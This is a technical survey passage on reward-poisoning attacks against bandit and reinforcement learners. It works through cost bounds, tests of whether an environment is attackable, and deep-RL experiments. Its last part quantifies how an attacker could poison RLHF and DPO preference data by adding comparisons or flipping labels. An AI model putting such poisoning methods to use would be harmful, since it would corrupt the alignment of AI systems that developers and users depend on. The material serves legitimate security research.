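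An attacker can mislead a learner at lower cost when the learner has more actions to choose from. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker with budget C can cause regret of order K · C against any bandit algorithm with K actions, even one that knows C. The attacker can hide the best of K similar actions by changing the reward only when the learner tries that action. The learner doesn't know which action is hidden, so it has to test all of them. The best possible guarantee for a known C therefore implies a minimum attack cost of only about gT/K.

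In linear bandits, the number of features d takes the place of K. Di and Gu prove a regret bound of order d√T + dC, which matches the lower bound up to logarithms, even when an adversary changes the true rewards from round to round. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) had left open whether this was possible. If the attacker must commit before the learner acts, the corruption term is only √d · C, where C counts the corruption on the worst action. With 100 features, the coefficient of C is then 10 instead of 100.

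Not knowing C can also hurt a learner when the attacker fixes every change before learning starts. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who sets prices and learns from corrupted responses. It proves that no algorithm without knowledge of C can guarantee regret of order C + log T against such an attacker with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

### The cheapest attack on UCB

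When the victim is a known bandit algorithm, the lower bounds can be much smaller than √T. For UCB with unbounded rewards, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* proves a minimum cost of order

lead + σ · √(log T),

where the lead is how much more the better of two actions pays than the target, and σ measures the noise. The bound applies to attacks that keep the better action to a small enough share of the rounds.

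In this version of UCB, an action's bonus after N tries is 3σ · √(log t/N). The proof looks at the last round t in which the learner takes the target. In that round the target ranks first, although the learner has tried the better action only N times and gives it a large bonus. The attacker must therefore have lowered the better action's average by about its lead plus its bonus. Lowering the average of N rewards by x costs N · x, so the total cost is at least about

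N · lead + 3σ · √(N · log t).

This is smallest when N = 1. Raising the target's average by the same amount instead would take a much larger total change to the rewards, because the learner has tried the target in almost every round.

The formula gives a minimum of about 1.3 over ten million rounds with σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.1, ignoring noise. The main part of Jun and colleagues' upper bound for the same case is 3.8, which is within a factor of three. The attack in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* matches the lower bound up to constants and factors of log log T.

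An attacker who knows the victim runs UCB can therefore succeed with a few units. An attack that has to work against every learner with √T regret needs on the order of √T units, or about 3,200 over the same ten million rounds.

For attacks that add fake records before UCB starts, the bounds can be even closer. When the target pays almost the minimum, Zeng and colleagues' upper and lower bounds agree in their leading constant as well as their order. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a lead of ρ for the target, the attacker needs about n = ρT good records and m = 9σ²(K − 1) · log T/ρ² bad ones. In the product n² · m, the lead ρ cancels:

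n² · m = 9σ²(K − 1) · T² · log T.

For a fixed total n + m, this product is largest when two thirds of the records go to the target, and it then equals 4(n + m)³/27. The total therefore has to be at least about

3.9 · (σ²(K − 1) · T² · log T)^(1/3),

whatever lead the attacker chooses. With ten actions, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, this is about 124,000 fake records, more than twice the 52,000 that the formula gives without its constants.

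## Can one tell in advance whether an environment is open to a cheap attack?

When every state-action pair has its own reward and rewards have no lower bound, an attacker can always make the target policy best without altering the target's own rewards, which keeps the total cost sublinear. But many learners predict rewards from features that several actions share, which makes this impossible for some targets. Anyone who knows the features and the true rewards can work out which targets these are before training starts.

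### How shared features restrict an attacker

A site with thousands of articles can't learn a separate click rate for each one, so it can describe each article by a few numbers, called features, and learn a weight for each feature. An article's predicted reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. A bandit with rewards of this form is a linear bandit.

Suppose the first feature measures how political an article is and the second measures how much of it is about sport. If the true weights are 0.9 and 0.3, a purely political article, with features (1, 0), earns a reward of 0.9, and a pure sports article, with features (0, 1), earns 0.3.

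An attacker wants the site to show a mixed article with features (0.5, 0.5) and a reward of 0.6. Whatever the weights are, the mixed article's reward is the average of the other two articles' rewards, so it can never be strictly best. If the attacker leaves its reward at 0.6, the two weights must add up to 1.2. Lowering the political weight below 0.6 then raises the sports weight above 0.6.

LinUCB, a standard algorithm for linear bandits, will never show this mixed article, even if the attacker changes every reward. It estimates the weights by regression and picks the article with the highest sum of predicted reward and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus for an even mixture of two different articles is always smaller than the average of their two bonuses, so at least one of the two has a higher sum than the mixture.

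An attacker can install a longer article with features (0.7, 0.7), which has a reward of 0.84. The weights still have to add up to 1.2. If both are 0.6, the other two articles each appear to have a reward of 0.6, so the target leads by 0.24. The attacker can't achieve a larger lead, because at least one of the weights must be 0.6 or more. To produce this lead, the attacker lowers the political article's reward by 0.3 and raises the sports article's by the same amount.

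Suppose some weighted average of the other actions' features equals c times the target's features. The same weighted average of their rewards is then always c times the target's reward, so at least one of those actions has a reward that high or higher. If the target's reward is r, its lead over the best other action is therefore at most (1 − c) · r. For the first target, c is 1 and the lead is at most zero. For the second, c is 0.5/0.7 = 0.714, and the lead is at most 0.286 × 0.84 = 0.24.

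### The condition for linear bandits

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, turn this into a general test. They hold the target action's reward at its true value and search for the false weights that give it the largest lead over the best of the other actions. The weight vector can have a norm of at most 1, which keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. They prove that a sublinear-cost attack exists exactly when this largest lead is positive.

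In the main example, the target action has features (0, 1), the other two actions have (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and both true weights are 1. Their rewards are therefore 1, 3 and 1. The other two actions' features average (0, 2), twice the target's, so c is 2 and the target trails the better of them by at least 1. Raising the target's reward widens the gap, because each unit added to it adds two units to the others' average. The attacker would have to push the target's reward below zero, which means changing it by more than 1 in nearly every round.

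Without the third action, false weights of (−2, 1) would make the target the best action by a margin of 1. The third action's reward is no higher than the target's, but its presence rules out a cheap attack.

In an ordinary bandit, each action has its own feature, so no average of the other actions' features is a multiple of the target's. Every target is therefore attackable, as Jun and colleagues had already found, as had Liu and Shroff.

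Wang and colleagues call an environment attackable only if a cheap attack exists against every no-regret learner. An environment therefore counts as unattackable if even one such learner resists, though others may still be easy to attack. For example, plain UCB could run on the three news articles by ignoring their features and keeping a separate average for each. An attacker could then install the mixed article at a cost of order log T, because shared features protect only learners that use them.

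An attacker who knows the features but not the true weights needs to learn only the target's reward before running the test. Wang and colleagues' attacker first reports rewards from an invented environment in which the target is best, and records the target's true reward each time the learner chooses it. The attacker then estimates the target's reward from these records and runs the test. If the test shows that the target can be made to look best, the attacker switches to reporting rewards based on the false weights that the test gives. A longer first stage makes the estimate more accurate but has a higher cost. Against LinUCB, the best length is about √T rounds, for a total cost of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Against Robust Phase Elimination, a learner designed to tolerate corruption, the cost is of order T^(4/5).

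### Choices that share parts

*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that choose a combination of parts and see the reward from each, as a route planner chooses road segments and sees the delay on each. The number of combinations can be exponential in the number of parts, so the paper counts an attack as cheap only if the run length it needs is polynomial in the number of parts. The attacker leaves the target combination's parts alone and sets the reward of every other part to zero. A rival combination still earns the reward from any parts it shares with the target. The gap is the target's reward minus the best rival's reward after these changes. The paper proves that a cheap attack exists if the gap is positive and doesn't if it is negative.

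When the learner chooses between routes, the attacker raises delays instead of cutting rewards. Suppose each segment has a delay between 0 and 1, and the target route has five segments with delays of 0.5, for a total of 2.5. A rival route with only two segments can't have a delay above 2, so the attacker can't make the target look fastest.

This can't happen with spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect every point of a network without loops. All spanning trees of a network have the same number of links, so replacing one of the target's links with a link of maximum cost never lowers the tree's total cost, and the gap is never negative.

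Balasubramanian and colleagues tested routes on part of the Flickr social network, with 1,892 nodes and 7,052 links. When they chose target routes with a negative gap, the attack's cost grew linearly and the learner rarely took the target route. When they generated targets randomly, the cost grew sublinearly.

A positive gap doesn't guarantee that an attacker who starts without knowing the rewards can find the attack. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an environment in which the attacker would accept any of n combinations but can keep the learner on only one of them. To find it, the attacker has to steer the learner through the candidates one at a time. To make one candidate look best, the attacker has to give false reports about the parts of the others, then reverse those reports before the learner will try the next candidate. Each reversal takes many times more observations than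 the last, so the total number of observations needed grows exponentially with n.

### The test for environments with many states

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the linear test to episodes of H steps. In a linear Markov decision process, every state-action pair has a list of d features, written φ(s, a). The average reward at step h is φ(s, a) · θₕ, where θₕ is a list of weights, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. Every policy's Q-values are therefore linear in the features. An ordinary table of rewards is the special case in which each pair has its own feature.

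The test looks for false weights θ†ₕ that give the target policy the largest possible lead g:

1. At every step, in every state the target policy visits, Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ g + Q†(s, a) for every other action a.
2. At every step, in every state the target policy visits, φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ.
3. At every step, the length of θ†ₕ is at most √d.

Q† is the value of taking an action and then following the target policy, calculated with the false rewards. The first constraint makes each target action better than its alternatives by at least g. The second leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the attacker does not have to alter any rewards while the learner follows the target. The third limits the size of the false rewards. Together these form a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve if there are finitely many states and actions.

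Let g\* denote the largest possible lead. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, who write it as ε\*, prove that a sublinear-cost attack exists exactly when g\* is positive. With one state and one step, the program reduces to Wang and colleagues' test, apart from the limit on the weights. For the (0.7, 0.7) article, g\* is 0.24.

The answer applies to only one target policy, so an operator has to decide which targets to worry about. A single program can cover a set of targets if they all visit the same states and the attacker would accept any combination of permitted actions in those states. Otherwise the operator has to solve a separate program for each target.

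### Why a positive value is enough

If g\* is positive, the attacker reports rewards calculated from θ†ₕ whenever the learner leaves the target policy. These false rewards are linear in the features, so the learner still faces a linear environment and its regret guarantee still applies. As in the tabular case, the guarantee limits the total cost, because the number of episodes in which the learner deviates is at most the regret divided by g\*.

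For the (0.7, 0.7) article, a learner with a regret of 1,000 shows other articles at most 1,000/0.24 ≈ 4,170 times. Each showing costs the attacker 0.3, so the total cost is at most about 1,250.

A learner that never explores can get stuck on the target without any attacker. Suppose it already estimates the weights as (0.6, 0.6). It shows the long article, receives the average reward of 0.84 that it predicted, and so never tries the political article, which would yield 0.9. *When Can Pure Exploitation Succeed in Linear RL?* (Saravanan and Salla, 2026) calls such a false environment a decoy. Under some inferior policy, a decoy produces the same observations as the true environment, but in the decoy that policy is optimal. The paper constructs an example with two steps, two actions and two features in which a purely greedy learner loses at least half a unit of reward per episode forever. An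 attacker who leaves the target's rewards alone is in effect building a decoy, and has to keep changing other rewards only because the learner explores.

### Why a negative value rules out a cheap attack

For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need one no-regret learner that resists every sublinear-cost attack when g\* is negative. They use LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values by regression, working backwards from the last step, and adds a bonus for features on which it has little data. The proof assumes that a cheap attack succeeds and derives a contradiction:

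1. The learner follows the target in nearly every episode. With high probability, it therefore takes each target action in each state the target visits a number of times proportional to T.
2. The attacker's changes add up to o(T). Spread over that many observations, they have a vanishing effect on the learner's estimates for the target actions. The effects of noise and of the bonuses also vanish, so these estimates approach the true values. The proof establishes this for the last step first and then works back to the first step.
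3. When the learner picks a target action, that action's estimate plus its bonus is at least as high as any other action's. The target's bonus is close to zero by now, so its estimate can trail the others by at most a vanishing amount.
4. The learner's estimates therefore provide weights under which the target keeps its true rewards and is at least as good as every alternative. Such weights would give g\* ≥ 0, which contradicts the assumption that it is negative.

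The weights in the last step must also satisfy the limit on their length. To ensure this, the proof uses a version of LSVI-UCB that shrinks its estimates toward zero with a strength that grows like the square root of the number of episodes. The usual version keeps that strength constant. This change raises the learner's regret bound from order √T to order T^(3/4), so the proof covers a slower learner than the "vanilla LSVI-UCB" named in the paper.

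### Two earlier results as special cases

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that their program reproduces Zhang and colleagues' threshold Δ₃, above which an attack exists. They replace the third constraint with a per-step bound, so that no false reward differs from the true one by more than Δ, and obtain

g\* = 2/(1 + γ) · (Δ − Δ₃).

This is positive exactly when Δ exceeds Δ₃.

However, Zhang and colleagues' attack keeps changing the rewards of target actions, which the program's second constraint forbids. In the one-state environment with rewards of 1 and 0.4 and γ = 0.9, the formula turns positive at Δ = 0.57, but an attacker who cannot change the target's reward needs a Δ above 0.6. The formula therefore gives the lead their attack achieves, but not the value of a program with the second constraint.

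The second special case is Rangi and colleagues' two-state counterexample, for which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report g\* = −0.1, meaning that the target falls short by 0.1. This value is right if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, but the third constraint doesn't ensure that. With four state-action pairs, √d is 2, so the constraint allows negative rewards. If the attacker could use them, g\* would be about 1.7. An operator whose rewards have a fixed range therefore has to add that range to the program as a constraint.

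### How tight is the characterisation?

The title of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' paper calls the characterisation tight, meaning that no environment falls between the two halves of the theorem. That claim depends partly on the definition of attackable. As in linear bandits, a negative g\* guarantees only that some no-regret learner resists. A different learner, such as one that keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, may still be open to a cheap attack.

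The case g\* = 0 is less settled than the theorem suggests. The argument for it covers only attacks that leave the target's rewards unchanged and report fixed false rewards elsewhere. An attacker could instead raise the target's rewards by an amount that shrinks as runs get longer, as Zeng and colleagues' attacker does when the target yields almost no reward.

Suppose three articles have one feature each, with true weights of (0, 0, 1), and the target has features (0.7, 0.7, 0), so its true reward is 0. If the attacker leaves the target's reward unchanged, the first two weights must add up to zero. At least one of the first two articles then appears to have a reward no lower than the target's, so g\* is 0. But false weights of (ρ, ρ, 0) raise the target's reward to 1.4ρ, at least 0.4ρ above every other article's. With ρ = 0.01 and a regret of 10,000 over 100 million rounds, the learner chooses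 another article at most 2.5 million times. The attacker changes the target's rewards by a total of up to 1.4 million and the other articles' rewards by up to 2.5 million.

If regret grows like √T and the attacker lets ρ shrink like T^(−1/4), the total cost grows like T^(3/4). The attack is therefore cheap at g\* = 0, which contradicts both this theorem and Wang and colleagues' theorem at that one value. Wang and colleagues' proof relies on the bonuses of rival actions, but an addition to the target's reward that shrinks this slowly stays larger than those bonuses.

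The mixed article with features (0.5, 0.5) also has g\* = 0, and LinUCB never shows it, so a value of zero doesn't determine whether a cheap attack is possible. Balasubramanian and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem because the outcome depends on how the learner breaks ties.

The program can also give a positive value when no cheap attack exists. It checks the target policy's lead only in states that policy visits, and its calculation has the learner return to the target policy after any deviation. But a deviation may lead to a state the target policy never visits, where another action yields more reward than the target policy's action. If the attacker can change each reward separately, it can set all the rewards in that state to zero, but shared features may prevent this.

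For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an episode has two steps. The target policy earns nothing in the first step and 0.48 in the second, from an action with features (0.4, 0.4) whose true weights add up to 1.2. Deviating in the first step leads to another state, with actions (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the target policy prescribes the first. The program can lower the first weight to 0.2 and raise the second to 1, so the deviation is valued at 0.2 and g\* is 0.28. But a learner that deviates can take the second action and earn 1. For any weights that add up to 1.2, the better of the two actions gives a reward of at least 0.6, more than the target policy's 0.48.

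The problem doesn't arise if the target policy visits every state. For other targets, the first constraint would have to use the best available action after a deviation instead of the target action.

### Testing the prediction on control tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks. The attacker wanted a running robot (Half-Cheetah) to run backwards, a car in a valley (MountainCar) to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright. None of these tasks is linear, so the researchers used CTRL, a method that trains a neural network to produce features in which rewards and transitions are approximately linear.

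CTRL learns different features each time it runs. The researchers stopped it early, adjusted its settings by hand and repeated it until they had 100 representations of each task with a positive g\* and 100 with a zero or negative one. They then attacked learners on each representation for up to 20,000 episodes. They measured success by whether the attack's cost grew more slowly over time and, separately, by whether the learner ended up behaving as the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction.

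| Task | Vulnerable: spending slowed | Vulnerable: target behaviour learned | Robust: spending didn't slow | Robust: target behaviour not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Depending on the task and the measure, attacks succeeded in 97 to 100% of the cases predicted to be vulnerable and failed in 88 to 95% of those predicted to be robust. Results were similar in FrozenLake, a grid world with a finite set of states.

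The spending measure is a weak test of sublinear cost. It fits a straight line to the attacker's total cost over the first 500 steps and checks whether later totals fall below that line on balance. An attack whose cost per step dropped by a tenth and then stayed constant would pass, although its total cost would still grow linearly.

The failures in the robust group are also weaker evidence than they look. By the theorem, every cheap attack fails against some learner, but the experiment used only an attack built from the program's solution. When g\* is negative, that solution doesn't make the target policy best, so the attack had little chance of working, and a different one might have done better.

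Each task appears in both groups. The running robot, for example, counts as vulnerable under 100 sets of features and robust under 100 others, so the prediction applies to a learned representation, not to the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees may not carry over to the original environment, although they write in their conclusion that the program accurately predicts attack success there.

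They also measured how errors in the inputs affect the prediction, using artificial linear environments with 20 states, five actions, 10 features and 10 steps. When g\* was more than 0.1 away from zero, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the reward weights left the prediction unchanged in at least 98% of cases. When g\* was within 0.1 of zero, the same noise left it unchanged in only 60%. Noise in the transition probabilities never reversed the sign of g\*, but even a little noise in the features often did. This is a problem for operators who rely on learned features, because the features are the input they are least certain of.

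### Attacking without knowing the environment

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also give a two-stage black-box attack, in which the attacker knows the features but not the rewards or transitions. For the first T₁ episodes, the attacker reports false rewards that favour the target while it learns enough about the transitions to confirm that the target is best under those rewards. It then records the true rewards that the learner earns by following the target. In the second stage, it uses these records to calculate penalties for all other actions and returns to the true rewards for target actions, apart from a temporary correction for what it reported earlier.

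Ignoring logarithms, the total cost is at most of order

H · T₁ + d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · S · (√(T · T₁) + T/√T₁),

where S is the number of states. The second part is smallest when T₁ is about √T, and the whole bound is then of order T^(3/4). Rangi and colleagues' black-box attack has a cost of order √T, but it requires unbounded rewards and sets them separately for each state and action.

The T^(3/4) bound comes with several conditions:

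- Episodes start within a known set of states and never leave it, whichever actions the learner takes.
- The learner is of the UCRL type, and what it visits is varied enough for the attacker to estimate the values it needs.
- The first stage confirms a lead of order 1/S within about √T₁ episodes, and the penalties in the second stage also produce a lead of order 1/S.
- All false rewards stay between 0 and 1, and the temporary correction adds up to at most H · T₁.
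- The learner's regret stays under control when the rewards change between the stages.

The proof assumes the last of these about the learner rather than deriving it from the learner's ordinary guarantee. If either stage fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues point out that another attack on the same environment might still work.

The bound is also too large to be informative for runs of realistic length. In an environment the size of their artificial ones, the factor in front of T^(3/4) is about 200,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. An attacker who changed every reward by the maximum of 1 would make changes totaling 10 per episode, and the bound falls below the attacker's cumulative total only after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

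## Do the bounds hold for neural networks and for rewards learned from human preferences?

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, so that a learner can handle camera images, joint angles and other inputs that almost never repeat exactly. Most of the proofs about reward poisoning then no longer apply. The safety thresholds for Q-learning assume that the learner keeps returning to every state and updates one table entry at a time. A network may never receive the same state twice, and each update also shifts its estimates for other states. The bounds on total cost assume a regret guarantee, which commonly used deep learning algorithms don't have. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* also points out that the optimisation problem behind the lowest-cost attacks grows with the number of states and actions, so an attacker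 can't solve it when both are continuous.

### What is left of the theory

An attacker can still train the learner in a false environment. Xu and Singh replace the regret guarantee with an assumption about how well an efficient learner does in a fixed environment that suits it. With probability at least 1 − p, its actions over T steps are on average at most a small distance q from the best ones. For discrete actions, the distance is 0 if the two actions match and 1 otherwise. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it is the difference between the two actions divided by the largest possible difference.

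Their attack subtracts

Δ · (distance between the learner's action and the target action)

from every reward. Target actions keep their true rewards, and in the discrete case every other action loses Δ. The attacker needs to know only the target policy. If the penalty makes that policy the best one and the learner meets the assumption, then

- the average distance from the target policy is at most q + p,
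- the largest single change is at most Δ,
- the total cost is at most (q + p) · Δ · T.

The first bound holds because the distance is at most q with probability 1 − p and never more than 1. The third follows because each change equals Δ times the distance. With q = 0.05, p = 0.01 and Δ = 5, the attack costs at most 0.3 per step, or 72,000 over 240,000 steps. Unlike a regret guarantee, the assumption doesn't require q to shrink as runs get longer, so it doesn't imply that the total cost grows sublinearly.

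For discrete actions, the tabular theory still shows that the penalty makes the target policy optimal if Δ exceeds the largest target disadvantage, χ. A black-box attacker can't calculate χ, so it has to guess.

Xu and Singh prove that their attack is optimal in the sense that it gives the target policy the largest possible lead in value over every rival. They compare it with other fixed false rewards that make the target policy best, leave the learner with an environment it can master, and change no reward by more than Δ times the action's distance from the target. None of these attacks changes the target policy's own value, and each can lower a rival's value by at most Δ times the distance the rival accumulates over an episode. Xu and Singh's attack lowers it by exactly that much. They don't prove that their attack has the lowest cost, and one that gives the target a smaller lead might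 cost less.

### Distance, total cost and largest change in experiments

Xu and Singh tested the attack on simulated control tasks with three kinds of target policy: randomly generated, mediocre and expert. An attacker might want an expert policy because it has a particular habit. The next table gives results for the random and expert targets. Its last column, from figures in the 2022 paper, gives the difference in average reward per step between the best and worst policies.

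| Task | Target | Δ | Distance, no attack | Distance, attack | Cost per step | Reward range per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Acrobot | expert | 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| CartPole | random | 5 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 1 |
| CartPole | expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Hopper | random | 20 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Hopper | expert | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 4 |
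| Walker2d | random | 30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Walker2d | expert | 30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 | 5 |

The attack brought the learner closer to the target in every case. The largest single change to a reward is five to six times the reward range, although Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited. For expert targets, the average change per step exceeds the range in three of the four tasks.

The experiments in MountainCar and HalfCheetah also varied Δ. When Δ was too small, the learner sometimes ended up no closer to the target policy than without an attack, presumably because the target was no longer the best policy. A larger Δ reduced the distance to the target but didn't always reduce the total cost, for the same reason as with a larger margin m in the tabular theory.

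Xu and Singh then capped the total amount by which an attacker could change the rewards, and the attack stopped at the cap. On MountainCar, they compared their attack with one that raises the target action's reward by Δ and lowers all others by Δ. The second attack changes every reward, so with Δ = 3 and a cap averaging 0.3 per step, it stops after a tenth of the run. The learner then soon began to correct itself. Xu and Singh's attack lasted longer, and the learner recovered slowly afterward because by then it rarely tried the actions that would have shown its mistake.

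### Ruining a learner can be cheaper than steering it

The 2022 paper, by the same two researchers and Qi Zeng, studied an attacker who wants the learner to perform badly but doesn't care how. The attacker can alter the reward on only a limited number of steps. One attack in the paper picks a random action for each state and penalises the learner for choosing anything close to it. In a maze, this stops the learner from reaching the exit if the penalised direction is the only correct one at some crossroads.

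On Hopper, where a good policy earns about 3,500 per episode, the researchers ran this attack against TD3 with reward changes of up to 25. They recorded the return of the best policy the learner found during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Share of steps altered | Chosen action penalised | Random steps altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,443 | 3,580 |
| 0.5% | 2,845 | 3,524 |
| 1% | 159 | 3,482 |
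| 2% | 23 | 3,021 |

Altering the reward by 25 on 1% of steps changes it by at most 0.25 per step on average, compared with 1.6 for installing a random policy on the same task. The two experiments used different learners, so this comparison is rough. Altering the reward on random steps had little effect because it penalises all actions equally, and a uniform penalty doesn't change the ranking of policies if episodes always have the same length. The attacks also failed in some cases, for example against one learner on LunarLander.

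Later work includes the control-task experiments of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026), which used learned features. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work since 2021, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) still call research on the security of reinforcement learning comparatively limited.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

Developers of language models often can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these comparisons and then train the language model to earn high rewards without straying far from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. Both methods usually assume that people prefer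 answer y to answer z with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r is the reward.

An attacker can add comparisons or flip the labels on existing ones, and its cost is the number of comparisons it adds or flips. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study added comparisons in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. Their attacker knows the environment, the data and the learner, and can write pairs of answers with any difference in features it needs. The reward model is linear, with weights w, and training includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² that keeps the weights small.

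Training converges to the attacker's target weights w† only if, at w†, the gradient of the loss on the comparisons cancels the gradient of the penalty.

1. Let c be the difference in reward between the two answers in a comparison under w†. The comparison then contributes c/(1 + e^c) to the outward pull.
2. If c is small, the answers hardly differ. If c is large, the model already expects the label and learns little from it. The contribution is largest at c ≈ 1.28, where it is about 0.278.
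3. The penalty's pull is λ‖w†‖². With no other data, the attacker therefore needs about λ‖w†‖²/0.278, or 3.6 · λ‖w†‖², comparisons.

Genuine comparisons may pull the other way. When each task consists of one prompt and one answer, Nika and colleagues prove that with N genuine comparisons the attacker needs at most

3.6 · (λ‖w†‖² + 2N‖w†‖),

rounded up. For λ = 1 and ‖w†‖ = 1, this is four comparisons if there are no genuine ones and about 72,000 if there are 10,000. The second figure assumes that every genuine comparison resists as strongly as possible. If the genuine data already favour the target policy, the attacker may need none.

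When RLHF has no penalty for straying from the reference policy, the analysis uses the test from the theory of planners, which checks only the target policy's neighbours. The bound then grows with the number of states times the number of actions. For a language model, that is the number of possible prompts times the number of possible answers, so the bound is too large to be useful.

### Does DPO resist better than RLHF?

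For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Let L be the distance between the weights of the target policy and those of the reference policy. Ignoring the tolerance they allow around the target, the attacker must add at least

3.6 · λL² − N

comparisons. The reason is the same balance of pulls. The comparisons have to supply a total pull of λL², and each one, genuine or fake, supplies at most 0.278. With no genuine data, the upper and lower bounds match. With genuine data, the upper bound grows roughly in proportion to N and also depends on how far the target is from the policy that clean training would produce. The paper gives no lower bound for RLHF.

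Suppose L = 10, λ = 1 and β = 0.1, where β sets how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference. If DPO and RLHF use the same features, the reward weights that produce the target policy have length βL = 1. An attacker with no genuine data to overcome then needs about 360 comparisons against DPO but only four against RLHF. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible than RLHF as the target moves away from the reference.

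The proof supports this conclusion only when the genuine data set is small. In the example, the lower bound for DPO reaches zero at about 360 genuine comparisons. The public data set HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons, so L would have to exceed 211 for the bound to require even one fake comparison.

The comparison also uses the same λ for both methods, although λ penalises reward weights in RLHF and policy weights in DPO. If the methods share features and the RLHF developer uses λ/β² instead, both developers minimise the same function and the difference in attack cost disappears.

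### The fewest labels an attacker must flip

An annotator can usually only choose between answers, not write them. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculate the fewest labels an attacker in that position must flip to produce a given reward model.

Suppose a reward model has a single feature, the length of an answer. Flipping one label where the preferred answer is 300 words longer has the same effect on the model as flipping three labels where it is 100 words longer. In general, a model with d fixed features depends on the labels only through d weighted sums. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of flips produce the same model, and the attacker can find the smallest by linear programming.

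Let x be the list of label changes in some attack that works, and let Px be the part of x that affects the d sums. Any other attack z with the same effect has the same part, so z · Px = ‖Px‖₂². This product can't exceed the total size of z times the largest entry of Px, which gives

number of flips ≥ ‖Px‖₂²/‖Px‖∞.

If the data set in the example consists of only the three short comparisons and the long one, flipping the three short ones gives Px = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75), ignoring signs. The bound is 0.75/0.75 = 1, and one flip is indeed enough.

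This calculation allows fractional label changes, as if many annotators judged each pair. In tests on artificial data, Kusaka and colleagues found that the lower bound was a quarter to a third of a simple estimate of the number of flips needed, and that the method reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

They also tried it on language models trained with DPO, starting from an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make answers longer.

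| Data set | Comparisons | Model | Features | Flips saved | Extra length before | Extra length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

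The reduction in flips was larger with more data and fewer features, as the theory predicts. In theory, the attack with fewer flips should have the same effect as the original, but on HH-RLHF it had less. For Phi-3.5-mini, using 30% fewer flips added only half as much length. The theory assumes fixed features, whereas DPO changed the whole network. When the features can change too, the guaranteed minimum number of flips falls to the number needed to attack a model with a single feature, the target reward itself. Kusaka and colleagues consider that minimum too pessimistic for real training.

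### When no set of flips is enough

An attacker who can write new answers can push the weights in any direction, but one who only flips labels can use only the comparisons already in the data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies this limit for DPO with log-linear policies, in which the features are fixed and only their weights change. Each flip then changes the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, by a fixed amount of at most 2β. The attacker has to cancel the gradient that clean data would produce at the target, so if that gradient has size G, the attack needs at least G/(2β) flips.

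The attacker needs more flips when they change the gradient in different directions. Suppose each flip changes the gradient by at most 1 and the attacker has to cancel a gradient of size 10. Ten flips could be enough if their changes all point the same way. A second bound in the paper requires at least 28 flips if the cosine of the angle between any two changes is at most 0.1, and at least 100 if the changes are all at right angles to each other. There may also be no set of flips that works, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues chose a set of flips first and defined the target from it, so a solution always existed. The experiments show that their algorithms can find such a solution, but they don't measure how often a real target has one.

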